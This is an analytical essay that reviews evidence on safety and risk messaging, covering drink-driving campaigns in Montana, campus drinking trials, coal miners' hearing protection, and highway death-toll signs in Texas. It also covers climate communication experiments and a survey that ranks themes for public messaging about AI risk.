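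The campaign, called MOST of Us Prevent Drinking and Driving, bought about $390,000 of television and radio time in 15 western counties from January 2002 to March 2003. One commercial showed a ranch family getting ready to ride their horses, while a voice said that four out of five young adults in Montana don't drink and drive and thanked viewers for doing their part. In the same counties, the organisers removed or severely restricted frightening advertisements, such as those showing mangled cars or child-sized coffins.

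The comparison area was 26 eastern counties, where the campaign was light and the usual frightening advertisements could continue. The researchers excluded the 15 counties in between from the comparison because broadcasts and travellers had carried the message there. They surveyed new samples of about 1,000 people in November 2002 and March 2003, and of 517 in June 2003, three months after the paid advertising ended.

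These are the main results, in per cent of respondents, with the last column in percentage points:

| Answer | West, Nov 2001 | West, June 2003 | East, Nov 2001 | East, June 2003 | Change in west minus change in east |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove within an hour of two or more drinks in the past month | 22.9 | 20.9 | 16.9 | 28.6 | −13.7 |
| Always arranges a sober driver before drinking | 41.7 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 32.0 | +15.0 |
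| Believes the average Montanan their age drove after drinking | 91.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 94.3 | −7.5 |
| Supports a lower legal alcohol limit | 63.5 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 61.8 | +16.5 |

NHTSA summarises the first row as a "13.7-percent relative decrease" in driving after drinking, and the second as a 15 per cent relative increase in always using a sober driver. These figures are the differences in percentage points between the changes in the west and the east, not percentage changes in the west alone. Driving after drinking fell by 2 points in the west, from 22.9 to 20.9 per cent, or about 9 per cent of the original figure. The other 11.7 points are the increase in the east. Likewise, 10.3 of the 15 points for sober drivers come from a decline in the east.

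### Did the campaign prevent an increase?

The campaign can be credited with the whole difference only if drink-driving would have risen as much in the west as in the east without it. Linkenbach and Perkins think that the eastern increase was probably seasonal, because people drink and drive more in the warmer months, and that the campaign protected the west from it.

That is possible, but the headline figures compare a November survey with a June one. The November 2002 survey, taken when the advertisements had been running for ten months, would have allowed a comparison within the same season. The east had also started with an unusually favourable figure, 16.9 per cent against 22.9 per cent in the west. If the first eastern sample included unusually few drink-drivers by chance, the next one would probably have looked worse regardless of the advertising.

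The samples were also small. Only about 220 of the 517 people in the last survey lived in the western counties, so the 20.9 per cent figure has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, and the 2-point fall in the west could easily be due to chance. The difference between the regions is statistically significant by the researchers' test, but it also relies on the small sample in the last survey.

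The organisers chose the western counties because they formed two television markets, so the regions were not assigned at random. The study in effect compared one treated region with one untreated region, and anything else that affected only one of them during those months, such as a police crackdown, would have looked like an effect of the campaign.

All the results are also self-reports. Westerners had heard for more than a year that most people their age don't drink and drive, so they knew which answers would sound respectable, and some may have changed their answers without changing their driving. Crash records could have shown whether driving changed, but Montana had too few fatal crashes for a reliable comparison, and its crash databases did not record where drivers lived. The state also had no central record of arrested drivers' blood alcohol.

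The figures on beliefs give another reason to suspect that something other than corrected beliefs produced part of the difference in behaviour between west and east. By June 2003, 95 per cent of westerners recalled the message when prompted, but 87 per cent still believed that the average Montanan their age drove after drinking. Relative to the east, that belief fell by 7.5 points and the behaviour by 13.7. If the advertisements worked by correcting this belief, they should not have changed the behaviour of more people than they convinced. However, some people may have lowered their estimates without changing their yes-or-no answer, and both figures are imprecise, so the mismatch doesn't refute the theory.

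The campaign also does not show that positive messages work better than frightening ones. The west got more positive advertising and less frightening advertising at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are impossible to separate. Nobody controlled how much frightening advertising the east received. A fair test would need at least three similar groups of counties: one with the positive campaign, one with an equally expensive frightening campaign, and one with neither.

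An earlier survey, from 2000, compared 18-to-24-year-olds by the prevention message they mainly remembered. Of those who mainly remembered a MOST of Us message, 15.5 per cent had driven after the last time they drank, compared with 28.9 per cent of those who remembered some other message and 25.2 per cent of those who remembered none. The other messages were not all frightening, so the survey only partly compares positive messages with fear-based ones. People who drink and drive may also pay more attention to a picture of a tombstone, in which case the messages may not have caused the difference.

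### Randomised trials on campuses

Ward and colleagues reproduce a CDC scale on which a practice counts as "supported" if a quasi-experiment, like the one in Montana, finds it effective, but as "well supported" only if a true experiment does, which requires random assignment. Random assignment is difficult for television campaigns but easier for colleges, where the social norms method began. Early campaigns on several campuses reported 18 to 21 per cent less high-risk drinking in as little as two years, but most were case studies without matched controls.

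William DeJong and colleagues ran two larger trials. In the first, published in 2006, they randomly assigned 18 colleges to run a social norms campaign about drinking or to serve as controls. After three years, relative to students at the control colleges, students at the campaign colleges drank less and thought their fellow students drank less. In the second, published in 2009, they repeated the experiment at 14 other colleges and found no significant effect on beliefs or drinking.

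The second set of campaigns failed to change what students believed, so the trial provides little evidence about whether correcting their beliefs would have changed their drinking. It does show that publicizing the true figures is not enough to make people accept them. DeJong and colleagues suggested that such campaigns may work less well where there are many bars and liquor shops nearby. Students who pass crowded bars every night may find the posters' figures hard to believe.

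Together, the two trials give little reason to expect a reliable benefit from the method. They also make the Montana result less convincing, because the link between message and belief, the first step in the theory, was weak there too.

### Recent work, and the gap between roads and plants

The full framework involves much more than advertisements, so a failed poster campaign doesn't refute it. A fair evaluation would follow an organisation through all seven steps, measure injuries or observed behaviour for several years, and compare the results with those of similar organisations that did something else. The examples in the centre's primer are the survey in Washington and the seat belt project in Utah. Neither these examples nor the MOST of Us campaign and the campus trials involve a high-hazard workplace such as a chemical plant or a mine, so their results are a poor guide to what the framework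 would do for an operator at a drain valve, whose employer can change the equipment as well as his beliefs.

The centre's work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been about road safety. Finley presented her advice on fear and hope in September 2025, and in March 2026 gave a webinar on rural road safety, *Making Safe the Easy Choice*. In February 2026 the centre completed a report on new messages for aggressive drivers, *Understanding Aggressive Driving and Ways to Reduce It* (Hanson, Green and colleagues, 2026). The messages came from a national study with drivers who admitted to driving aggressively. According to the Center for Health and Safety Culture, these drivers viewed the messages positively and reported "encouraging changes in awareness and beliefs". That is a sensible check before a campaign, but it doesn't show whether the drivers became less aggressive on the road.

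## Field tests of warnings on coal miners and Texas drivers

A trial among Appalachian coal miners compared positive messages with frightening ones, which the Montana campaign did not do. Different mines received different messages, but the trial relied on what the miners reported about themselves. A later study of road signs in Texas counted crashes instead, and examined a warning that people see while they are already busy with a dangerous task.

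### Postcards to 23 coal mines

Coal mining damages hearing gradually. *Using the Extended Parallel Process Model to Prevent Noise-Induced Hearing Loss* (Murray-Johnson, Witte and colleagues, 2004) cites research in which more than 90 per cent of coal miners had moderate to significant hearing loss by retirement. Roof bolters, who pin the rock above a tunnel with steel bolts, work in average noise of 98 to 108 decibels, above the limit of 90 for an eight-hour day. Earplugs and earmuffs help, but only if miners wear them consistently.

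Several of the same researchers then tested messages about hearing protection, as Stephenson, Witte and colleagues describe in *Using persuasive messages to encourage voluntary hearing protection among coal miners* (2005). They chose 23 mines in West Virginia and Pennsylvania and randomly assigned six to get positive postcards, six negative, six neutral and five none. They picked 50 miners at random from each mine, and those in the first three groups received two cards in the post, a week apart. Safety representatives also hung poster versions of the cards near lockers, time clocks and drinking fountains.

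The front of each card had a colour picture and a short phrase, such as "it ALWAYS helps to wear hearing protection". The researchers chose the fronts by asking 36 miners at a training seminar to rate 33 drafts. The positive cards made these miners feel happy and glad, the negative cards made them feel anxious, scared and upset, and the neutral cards did neither. Every card had the same text on the back, with a statement that up to 90 per cent of miners suffer significant hearing loss during their careers and a list of ways miners could protect themselves.

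A week after the second card, the researchers sent out a survey, and 324 miners (307 according to the abstract), or 28 per cent, answered it. Some of these answers came after the researchers telephoned mines that had returned fewer than ten surveys. About six weeks after the cards went out, 246 of these miners answered the same questions again. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Answer | Positive | Negative | Neutral | No card |
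|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wears hearing protection, first survey | 5.22 | 4.29 | 5.04 | 4.48 |
| Wears hearing protection, second survey | 5.30 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.73 |
| Intends to wear it regularly, first survey | 5.91 | 5.47 | 5.98 | 5.40 |
| Intends to wear it regularly, second survey | 6.15 | 5.58 | 5.96 | 5.45 |
| Feels manipulated into wearing it, first survey | 2.35 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| Feels manipulated into wearing it, second survey | 1.92 | 2.78 | 2.70 | 2.85 |
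| Thinks safety campaigns exaggerate hearing loss, second survey | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.57 | 3.18 |

In both surveys, miners who got positive or neutral cards reported wearing hearing protection more often than those who got negative cards or none. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that positive messages were the most effective way to introduce the subject to miners.

### Cheerful cards against plain ones

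Positive cards scored 0.18 points higher than neutral ones on reported use in the first survey and 0.04 points lower in the second, and neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The figures therefore support a narrower conclusion. If the trial is right, safety managers have reason to avoid frightening pictures but don't need to find cheerful ones.

Miners who got the frightening cards reported slightly less use than miners who got no card, but the gap of 0.19 points is well within what chance would produce. The cards seem to have neither backfired nor improved behaviour, despite the useful advice on the back.

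The trial also did not test hope. The researchers selected the positive cards because they made people happy and glad, but a miner can enjoy a pleasant picture without believing that he will keep his hearing or knowing how. The experiment varied only the mood of the picture on the front. All three groups' cards carried the alarming statistic about 90 per cent of miners and the list of things to do, which could have given a miner hope in the fuller sense.

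The second survey contains the best evidence for the positive cards. Miners who had received them felt less manipulated than everyone else, averaging 1.92 against 2.70 or more in the other groups. But miners who had received no card scored 2.85, so the question cannot have measured only resentment of the postcards. Some of the resentment was probably about foremen, or about the federal noise rules introduced about 18 months earlier. The negative cards did exactly as well as the positive ones on the other defensive response in the surveys, the belief that safety campaigns exaggerate.

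Witte's model would have predicted a larger effect from a frightening card with advice on the back. Interviews before the trial suggest why the card failed. Murray-Johnson and colleagues had talked to 31 miners in four groups, and all of them already found hearing loss frightening. One said he hadn't had a hearing test in more than 15 years and wasn't planning on one. Several thought their hearing was so bad that protection could no longer help. In Pennsylvania, many miners doubted that earmuffs worked in such noise, and the researchers concluded that a campaign would have to persuade miners that they could wear hearing protection and still hear "roof talk", the sounds a mine roof makes before it gives way. A miner who thinks earplugs might stop him hearing a rockfall has a good reason not to wear them, even if he is frightened of going deaf.

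A better message might have addressed that worry directly or used the miners' opinion of one another. *An examination of antecedents to coal miners' hearing protection behaviors* (2008) suggests that appeals to social norms may be the most effective way to persuade coal miners. This is the same idea as Montana's, but the paper's evidence is survey correlations rather than a trial of such messages.

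### How much 23 mines can show

Stephenson and colleagues analysed the answers as if each miner had been randomly assigned to a group individually, but the study assigned whole mines. Miners at the same mine share a foreman, a noise level and a supply of earplugs, so their answers probably resemble one another. If so, each additional miner from the same mine adds less information than a miner from a new mine.

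Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of respondents per mine, and *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in the answers that comes from differences between mines. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent miners. The trial had 324 respondents in 23 mines, or about 14 per mine. The paper doesn't report *ρ*. If it is 0.05, a plausible value, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.05 = 1.65. If it is 0.10, which is also plausible, the design effect is 2.30.

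The last two columns of the table show the gap in reported use between positive and negative cards, divided by its standard error. With so few mines, a gap needs to be about 2.1 standard errors to count as significant. (The second survey had only about 11 respondents per mine, so its correction is a little smaller.)

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | The 324 miners are worth | Gap in first survey | Gap in second survey |
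|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 1.00 | 324 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 196 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 141 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The gap between positive and negative cards probably survives the correction in the first survey, but in the second it may be due to chance. The researchers' own combined test of behaviour, intentions and attitudes was no longer significant in the second survey. The advantage of positive cards over no cards is weaker still, falling from 2.7 standard errors in the first survey to about 2.1 or 1.8 after the correction.

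With only five or six mines in each group, random assignment may not have made the groups similar, and nobody surveyed the miners before the cards went out. If one of the six mines in the positive group had a foreman who sent people home for not wearing earmuffs, and its miners scored 2 points higher for that reason, the group's average would rise by a third of a point.

The survey may have affected the answers. The researchers attached both postcards to the questionnaire to make sure that people had seen them, so miners rated their own use of earplugs with a message about earplugs in front of them. That could have inflated the ratings in all three groups that were sent cards, compared with the miners who got none. It doesn't explain why the negative cards did worse than the others, unless they annoyed people and made them answer more frankly. The trial is useful evidence against assuming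 that a frightening picture will help, but weak evidence for anything more precise, because fewer than three in ten miners replied and no one observed them underground.

### The engineers' case for scare tactics

Some safety professionals draw the opposite lesson from the research on fear. In the chemical engineers' magazine *CEP*, Renato Prestes and TJ Larkin (2018) advise plants to "scare" their employees after a fire, explosion or death. Prestes ran safety at a chemical company, and Larkin is a partner in a consultancy that helps companies communicate with employees, so he has a commercial interest in the advice.

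They start from the problem that the people involved in an accident never forget it, while everyone else gets a short email. They cite a study of oil refineries in which staff remembered most major incidents for only about three years. They recommend showing an artist's drawing of the worst moment, accurate and without needless gore, together with an easy action that would have prevented the accident. One example shows a contractor who died when the storage tank he was cleaning exploded. A colleague had already detected an explosive atmosphere in the tank, but nobody had warned the contractor. The easy action is to put up a sign.

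This is close to Witte's high-threat, high-efficacy message, and more careful than the article's title, *Use Scare Tactics to Communicate Major Incidents*, suggests. Prestes and Larkin accept that moderate fear works as well as horror. They also sensibly choose hazards that workers can take simple steps to avoid, such as clipping a harness to an anchor, which is much easier than giving up smoking. In 70 per cent of deaths linked to lockout errors (failures to isolate a machine or pipe before working on it), the worker had not tried to lock anything out, and about half of those killed in falls from height were wearing a harness.

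But their evidence doesn't show that fear is what changes behaviour. In one experiment they describe, 30 per cent of people got a tetanus injection after seeing frightening pictures along with a map, a phone number and the clinic's opening hours, compared with 3 per cent of those who got the message without those details. The tenfold difference comes from the information about how to get to the clinic. They also claim that fear appeals often double behaviour change, citing a press release about the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues. The average effect in that meta-analysis was much smaller, and it combined behaviour with attitudes and intentions.

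They also want supervisors to deliver the message face to face. They estimate that close to 70 per cent of employees will adopt a new behaviour if a supervisor asks them in person, compared with 2 or 3 per cent after an email, a video or something in print. If so, a plant that follows their advice may well improve, but most of the improvement could come from the conversation. A fair test would have supervisors at some plants show the drawing, while supervisors at others explained the same accident and precaution without it.

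The miners' trial doesn't settle the matter. Prestes and Larkin could say that it used the weakest channel, posted cards and posters, to warn of a harm that takes decades. A tank explodes suddenly, by contrast, and the warning sign costs almost nothing. Their approach seems most defensible where staff underestimate the hazard, the precaution is easy and someone is there to answer questions. Even then, safer equipment may protect people better. In another of their examples, a painter died on a lifting platform because an employee had jammed its safety button down with a nail. A button that couldn't be jammed that way would protect even people who never saw the drawing.

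### A death toll above the highway

Since 2012, many American states have used electronic highway signs to display the number of deaths on their roads that year. A typical message in Texas read "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads". Officials hoped the number would make people drive more carefully.

Hall and Madsen (2022), in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, found that showing the death toll on Texas road signs was followed by more crashes. The state's transport department told its engineers to show the toll in only one week of each month, the week before a meeting of the Texas transportation commission. The meeting dates have no obvious connection with how dangerous the roads are, so Hall and Madsen could compare those weeks with other weeks. Simply comparing signs with and without the message would have been misleading, because engineers tend to show it when nothing more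 urgent is happening, and those are safer times.

Jonathan Hall, an economist, and Joshua Madsen, an accounting professor, set out the method in a 2020 working paper with the same title. For each stretch of road after a sign, they compared crashes at the same hour on the same weekday within a month. For example, they might compare crashes between 2 and 3 p.m. on Thursday 18 July 2013, in a campaign week, with crashes in that hour on the other Thursdays in July. They allowed for rain and holidays. They also checked the two and a half years before the campaign began and found that the same weeks of the month had not been worse near the signs.

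Jordan (2022) reports in *Posting traffic death toll on highway signs may cause more crashes* that the published analysis covered 880 signs and 844,939 crashes. In campaign weeks there were 1.35 per cent more crashes over the 10 km after a sign. This figure understates the effect of the message itself, because the signs also had to show travel times and accident alerts, so they displayed the death toll for only part of the week.

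Hall and Madsen therefore used the campaign calendar as an instrumental variable, something that changes how often the message appears but should not affect crashes in any other way. Their working paper puts the increase in crashes at 1.36 per cent and the increase in the share of time the message was on display at 30.2 percentage points. If all the extra crashes come from the extra display time, then showing the message raises crashes by

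1.36 ÷ 0.302 ≈ 4.5 per cent

over the next 10 km. Engineers often switched the message on a day or more early, and when Hall and Madsen counted the campaign from the Sunday, the estimate rose to 7.9 per cent. The increase of 8 per cent in *How safe are the electronic safety signs on Texas highways?* (2022), a local news story, appears to be this higher figure.

### Why a warning might cause crashes

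Hall and Madsen blame distraction. They think a shocking number adds to a driver's cognitive load, the amount of mental work he is doing at once, and leaves him less attention for the road. In an interview with Jordan, Madsen asked, "What's the cost of the two-second distraction?" On a busy interchange, a distraction that long could cause a collision.

Several patterns in the working paper fit this explanation. The increase in crashes was largest over the first kilometre after the sign, about half a minute's drive at highway speed, where it was 1.8 per cent. It shrank farther down the road. The message increased crashes more on complicated stretches of road, with more lanes, junctions and traffic. It increased collisions between vehicles but not single-vehicle crashes, which suggests that drivers made small mistakes, such as drifting out of a lane, more than large ones, such as leaving the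 road.

The size of the number mattered too. The signs show the previous year's total in January and switch to the current year's count in February. In February, when the number was smallest, the message seemed to reduce crashes by 3.6 per cent, though this result was only marginally significant. The effect worsened over the year and was worst in January. From January to February, the effect on crashes fell by 11 percentage points, which is hard to put down to the weather. The message also seemed to help on the simplest stretches of road.

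Defensive responses of the kind Witte describes would produce a different pattern of crashes. The Texas message meets her conditions for failure because it states a threat and offers nothing to do about it. But a driver who reacts by deciding that fatal crashes happen to other people would presumably drive the same way 50 km later, so the harm would not cluster after the signs. Distraction also doesn't require fear, since a driver may be distracted just by doing arithmetic. Hall and Madsen suggest that anxiety could add to the mental load, but nobody measured what the drivers felt or where they looked.

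Reminders of death don't always have this effect. *Effects of roadside memorials on drivers' risk perception and eye movements*, a study in which people watched videos of road scenes, found that memorials to crash victims may catch the eye but have little influence on behaviour. But watching a video is much easier than driving, so the participants had attention to spare.

### Officials' objections and a study in Virginia

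The Texas transport department responded that there were "too many unknowns to draw any firm conclusions", including assumptions about driver psychology. According to *How safe are the electronic safety signs on Texas highways?*, the department also said it had stopped showing death tolls some time before. In early 2021, the Federal Highway Administration had discouraged states from posting such statistics.

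The department has a point about psychology, because Hall and Madsen infer it from where and when crashes happened. But a highway agency can decide to turn off a sign without knowing why crashes follow it.

Iowa had posted its death toll since 2013. Its spokeswoman told Jordan that this was a single study in one place and that the state knew of no replication. She also said the state had never heard of its messages contributing to a crash. This is a weak argument, because nobody could notice an increase of 1 or 2 per cent by reading crash reports, and few drivers will tell a police officer that they were looking at a safety message. She added that spot checks near the signs had found no noticeable decrease in speeds, which gives little reason to keep the signs.

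Gerald Ullman, a transport engineer at Texas A&M University, called the analysis solid in a commentary published with the study in *Science*, but he doubted that drivers process large and small death tolls differently. His doubt deserves some weight, because the monthly pattern is measured against only two Octobers, two Novembers and two Decembers from before the campaign. A couple of unusually safe weeks in those months could make the same months in later years look worse by comparison.

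The Texas study has a broader statistical problem, similar to the one in the miners' trial. All of Texas had its campaign in the same week, so anything else that affected the state's roads that week affected crashes near all the signs at once. Hall and Madsen allowed for crashes being related within a small area in a given month, but treated different areas as independent. Although the study has tens of millions of hourly observations, it covers only 65 months of campaigns, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

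Hall and Madsen's statewide figures also need caution. They estimate that campaign weeks had 2.0 per cent more crashes across Texas, but only 38 per cent of highway crashes happened within 10 km after a sign. An increase of 1.36 per cent on those stretches would raise the state's highway crashes by only about half a per cent. They note that the statewide result comes almost entirely from unusually safe weeks before the campaign began. Their estimate that the messages caused 2,600 extra crashes and 16 deaths a year in Texas is also larger than a 1.36 per cent increase near the signs implies. About 106,000 crashes a year happened near the signs, of which some 24,000 would fall in campaign weeks, and 1.36 per cent of those is about 330. The number of deaths is an extrapolation, because fatal crashes were too rare for the study to detect a change in them.

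The nearest thing to a second test is *Messaging and Driving* (Cardazzi, 2021), which studied 352 signs in Virginia between 2017 and 2020. Safety slogans, such as "Buckle Up For Safety", led to no more crashes than the usual travel times. But signs that alternated between two or more pages of text led to more crashes, accounting for about 1.5 per cent of the state's total in 2019. Traffic near them also slowed by 2 to 4 per cent.

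This supports the idea that reading a sign can use up attention a driver needs, but it doesn't replicate the Texas result, because the slogans included no death toll. It also suggests that a message's layout may matter as much as how grim it is, although layout alone would not explain why the effect in Texas dropped when the count started again. There is no evidence that the signs did any good overall and reasonably good evidence that they did harm, though the exact size of the harm and the role of shock remain uncertain.

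### Warnings at the wrong moment

The coal miners saw their posters at lockers and drinking fountains, where they didn't have to watch a machine, so distraction can't explain why the frightening ones failed. The drivers saw their warnings while travelling at 100 km an hour. A message can therefore fail because it doesn't persuade people or because it distracts them, and an experiment with students in a quiet room can only reveal the first kind of failure.

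This gives the plant manager a reason to think about where the burn photographs hang. At the morning meeting, an operator can look at them, feel uneasy and ask a question. If they hang above the drain valve, they compete with the pressure gauge for his attention when he most needs to read it. The danger is probably greatest on the jobs that seem to need the strongest warning, because those tend to be complicated. The Texas study looked at drivers, so its findings may not apply to plant work, but moving a photograph takes almost no effort.

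Signs at the valve may still help. Hall and Madsen distinguish general warnings, like "driving is dangerous", from specific ones, like "sharp turn ahead", and cite earlier studies in which signs about fog or slippery roads got drivers to slow down. Such a sign tells the driver what to change about the task he is already doing. "Read the gauge before opening" works the same way at the valve, whereas "Three people burned this year" distracts the operator from the task.

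## Hope and alarm in messages about climate change and AI

Messages about climate change or dangerous AI systems are meant to get people to act against a harm that would affect everyone, mostly in the future, and that no single person can do much to prevent. Someone who gives up flying, or writes to his representative about AI, bears the whole burden himself and changes the outcome by an amount too small to measure. By contrast, a miner who wears earplugs protects his own hearing, and a driver who slows down is safer within seconds.

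Climate researchers distinguish personal efficacy, the belief that one can contribute to solving the problem, from societal efficacy, the belief that society can solve it. A voter may know how to sign a petition and still doubt that any government will act on it. Witte's model predicts that frightening messages will do badly with people who feel this powerless. But hopeful messages can also give people less reason to help, if they suggest that others have the problem under control. *Can you picture it* (2025), a paper on climate communication, reports that some scholars think frightening messages leave people feeling helpless, while others think people become complacent without a sense of threat.

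### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared alarming and encouraging messages in one experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one of eleven interventions, each meant to last about five minutes at most, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

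| Intervention | What participants read or did |
|---|---|
| Negative emotions | Read a grim account of what climate change will do, with pictures |
| Psychological distance | Read about recent disasters in their region and wrote how climate change would affect their community |
| Letter to the future | Wrote to a child who would read the letter as an adult in 2055 |
| Letter from the future | Wrote to themselves from the year 2030 |
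| Collective action | Read about protests that changed policy and global problems that people had solved, such as damage to the ozone layer |
| Working together | Read a flier inviting them to join others in reducing their carbon footprint |
| Changing norms | Read that more and more people are taking action |
| Beliefs about others | Guessed how many of their compatriots call climate change an emergency, then saw the survey figure |
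| Scientific consensus | Read that 99 per cent of climate scientists agree that the climate is changing, mainly because of humans |
| National way of life | Read that climate change threatens their country's way of life and that protecting nature is patriotic |
| National loyalty | Read that their nation can rise to any challenge, next to a picture of its flag |

Afterwards, all participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies on scales from 0 to 100. Those who used social media also said whether they would share a fact there about meat, dairy and carbon emissions. The final task tested effort. Participants could work through up to eight pages of 60 numbers, picking out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and could stop at any time. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

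Different messages did best on different outcomes. The exercise about nearby disasters raised belief most, by 2.3 points, and the letter to a child raised policy support most, by 2.6 points. The grim account raised willingness to share most, by 12.1 per cent. But none of the eleven groups completed more pages of numbers than the control group, and several completed fewer, including the groups that read the grim account or wrote to a child.

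Whether a campaigner would choose the grim account therefore depends on whether they count shares or trees planted. A message can increase one kind of engagement with a risk while reducing another. The letter to a child raised support for climate policies but lowered effort, even though people who supported the policies more also planted more trees in every group of the experiment. Surveys can hide such conflicts, because a correlation between support and effort does not show that a message that raises support will also raise effort.

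Readers also responded differently to the grim account. It seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* reports an explanation from the psychologist Robb Willer, whose own research found a similar effect. People committed to seeing the world as stable and fair may respond defensively to a message that threatens that view, and discount the evidence.

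### Despair or fatigue?

The messages that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, while the control group had to spend only ten seconds on its passage. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people who had just spent several minutes reading and writing may have had less patience for the rows of numbers in the tree-planting task. The grim account did not necessarily reduce planting by driving people to despair.

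When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five of the shorter messages appeared to increase tree planting. This adjustment may mislead, because participants partly chose how long to spend, and keen ones may both read for longer and complete more pages. There was also little room for improvement, because 53 per cent of the control group completed all eight pages. The experiment is good evidence that alarm didn't raise effort, but it can't show whether alarm lowered effort by making people feel helpless.

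The researchers estimate that the 333,333 trees participants earned will, once fully grown, offset the carbon dioxide from supplying energy to 1,260 American homes, an effect small enough that feeling helpless would have been understandable. Making people think harder about their own contribution may not help either. A later experiment of the same type, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their carbon footprint, a method that environmental agencies promote widely, did not change what they did.

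The encouraging messages did no better on effort. The message about successful collective action, which was the closest to hope in Snyder's sense, raised policy support among people who already had at least a modest belief in climate change, but it did not get them to plant more trees than the control group. Correcting people's beliefs about their compatriots, much as the Montana drink-driving campaign did, had no effect on belief in climate change or policy support. In a linked study, academics tried to predict the results for Americans, but none of their forecasts for tree planting beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work. This is a reason to distrust anyone's intuition about which emotion will motivate people.

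### How good news can make people complacent

In 2014, for the first time in 40 years, global carbon emissions did not grow. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news like this would encourage people to do more. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help reduce emissions than those who read the pessimistic one.

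The optimists had hoped that good news would raise efficacy enough to make up for any loss of urgency. The message didn't raise efficacy, and it removed some of the worry that had been pushing people to act. The plant manager could make the same mistake by announcing that solvent sprays have halved this year without explaining how her crew can keep reducing the danger.

Good news can also suggest that somebody else is dealing with the problem. The British Psychological Society's *Want people to care about the environment?* describes experiments in which people who read about scientific progress reported weaker environmental attitudes and intentions than people who read an article casting doubt on that progress. Students who had read about progress also chose to spend less on a factory's air filters in a hypothetical business decision.

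Both comparisons are between good and bad news, so part of the difference may come from bad news stirring people up rather than good news calming them down. They also concern motivation and hypothetical choices. Still, it is plausible that good news calms people down, and climate campaigners call this "hopium", a blend of hope and opium.

### Hope about what?

Whether hope makes people complacent seems to depend on what they are hopeful about. In a 2019 survey, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues separated constructive hope from false hope. According to Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024), people with constructive hope agreed with statements like "humanity will rise to the occasion", while people with false hope thought there was no need to worry because nature would take care of global warming. Marlon and colleagues also separated constructive doubt, the belief that most people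 are unwilling to act, from fatalistic doubt, the belief that humans can't affect the climate at all.

Constructive hope and constructive doubt were both associated with greater willingness to contact officials, sign petitions and support climate policies, while false hope and fatalistic doubt were associated with less. A pessimist who doubts that other people will make the effort may therefore be easier to mobilise than an optimist who trusts nature to solve the problem, because the pessimist still believes that action would matter.

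Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, pooled 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which they defined as action, intentions, policy support and seeking information. The correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, differ sharply with the object of hope:

| What people are hopeful about | Correlation with engagement |
|---|---|
| Being able to act on climate change | 0.40 |
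| Life in general | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 0.13 |
| Climate change not being a problem | −0.40 |

Hope that rests on denying the problem goes with doing less, as people who worry about complacency would expect, but hope about one's own ability to act goes with doing more. This distinction is the best reply to that worry. But the cause may run the other way, since joining a campaign may make people hopeful. In *A wise person plants a tree*, a study based on interviews in Poland, participants sounded most hopeful when they talked about protests, and they distrusted the idea that technology would save everyone without sacrifices.

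The evidence for hope is much weaker in experiments, which are better at separating cause from effect. On average, messages and exercises meant to raise hope increased engagement by a *d* of only 0.08, which means that about 53 of every 100 people who received one would score above the median of those who did not. Messages saying that society can solve the problem had an effect of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Messages about what the reader could personally do had an effect of 0.18, based on only two tests. The largest effect, 0.49, came from two in-depth programmes, but both studies compared participants before and after the programme and had no control group.

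Geiger and colleagues found no general tendency for hope to reduce engagement. Messages promising that the environment could stay as it is if people act may be an exception, but their effect of −0.18 narrowly missed statistical significance. Hopeful messages about climate change therefore look fairly safe but weak. Frightening messages had a larger average effect, 0.29, in Tannenbaum's meta-analysis, but that average comes mostly from studies of health hazards that readers could avoid by their own actions, so it doesn't show that fear would work better than hope against a collective risk.

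### Extinction against jobs and children

Many people who campaign about AI risk warn that advanced systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked with two other organisations to find out whether this warning is the best way to get the public to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling.

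Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The abstract claims that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but the detailed results show it fourth of the six among 18-to-24-year-olds.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people might resist messages about extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. Their results fit the lack of experience better than the avoidance of death. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also brings death to mind, but it did better than inequality or mental health. The theme of children came near the top, and people discussing it in focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died after becoming attached to chatbots. Another study of AI messages,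 summarised in the forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, also suggests that stories about people convey the risk better than abstract examples.

The survey has limits that matter for anyone planning a campaign. Its forced choices rank the 18 messages against each other but don't measure whether any of them persuades people. It had no control group that saw no message, and no one had to sign or send anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could lower a whole theme's ranking, as a sentence about an AI therapist did for mental health. Although the jobs theme ranked first, people in the focus groups rarely connected losing their job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

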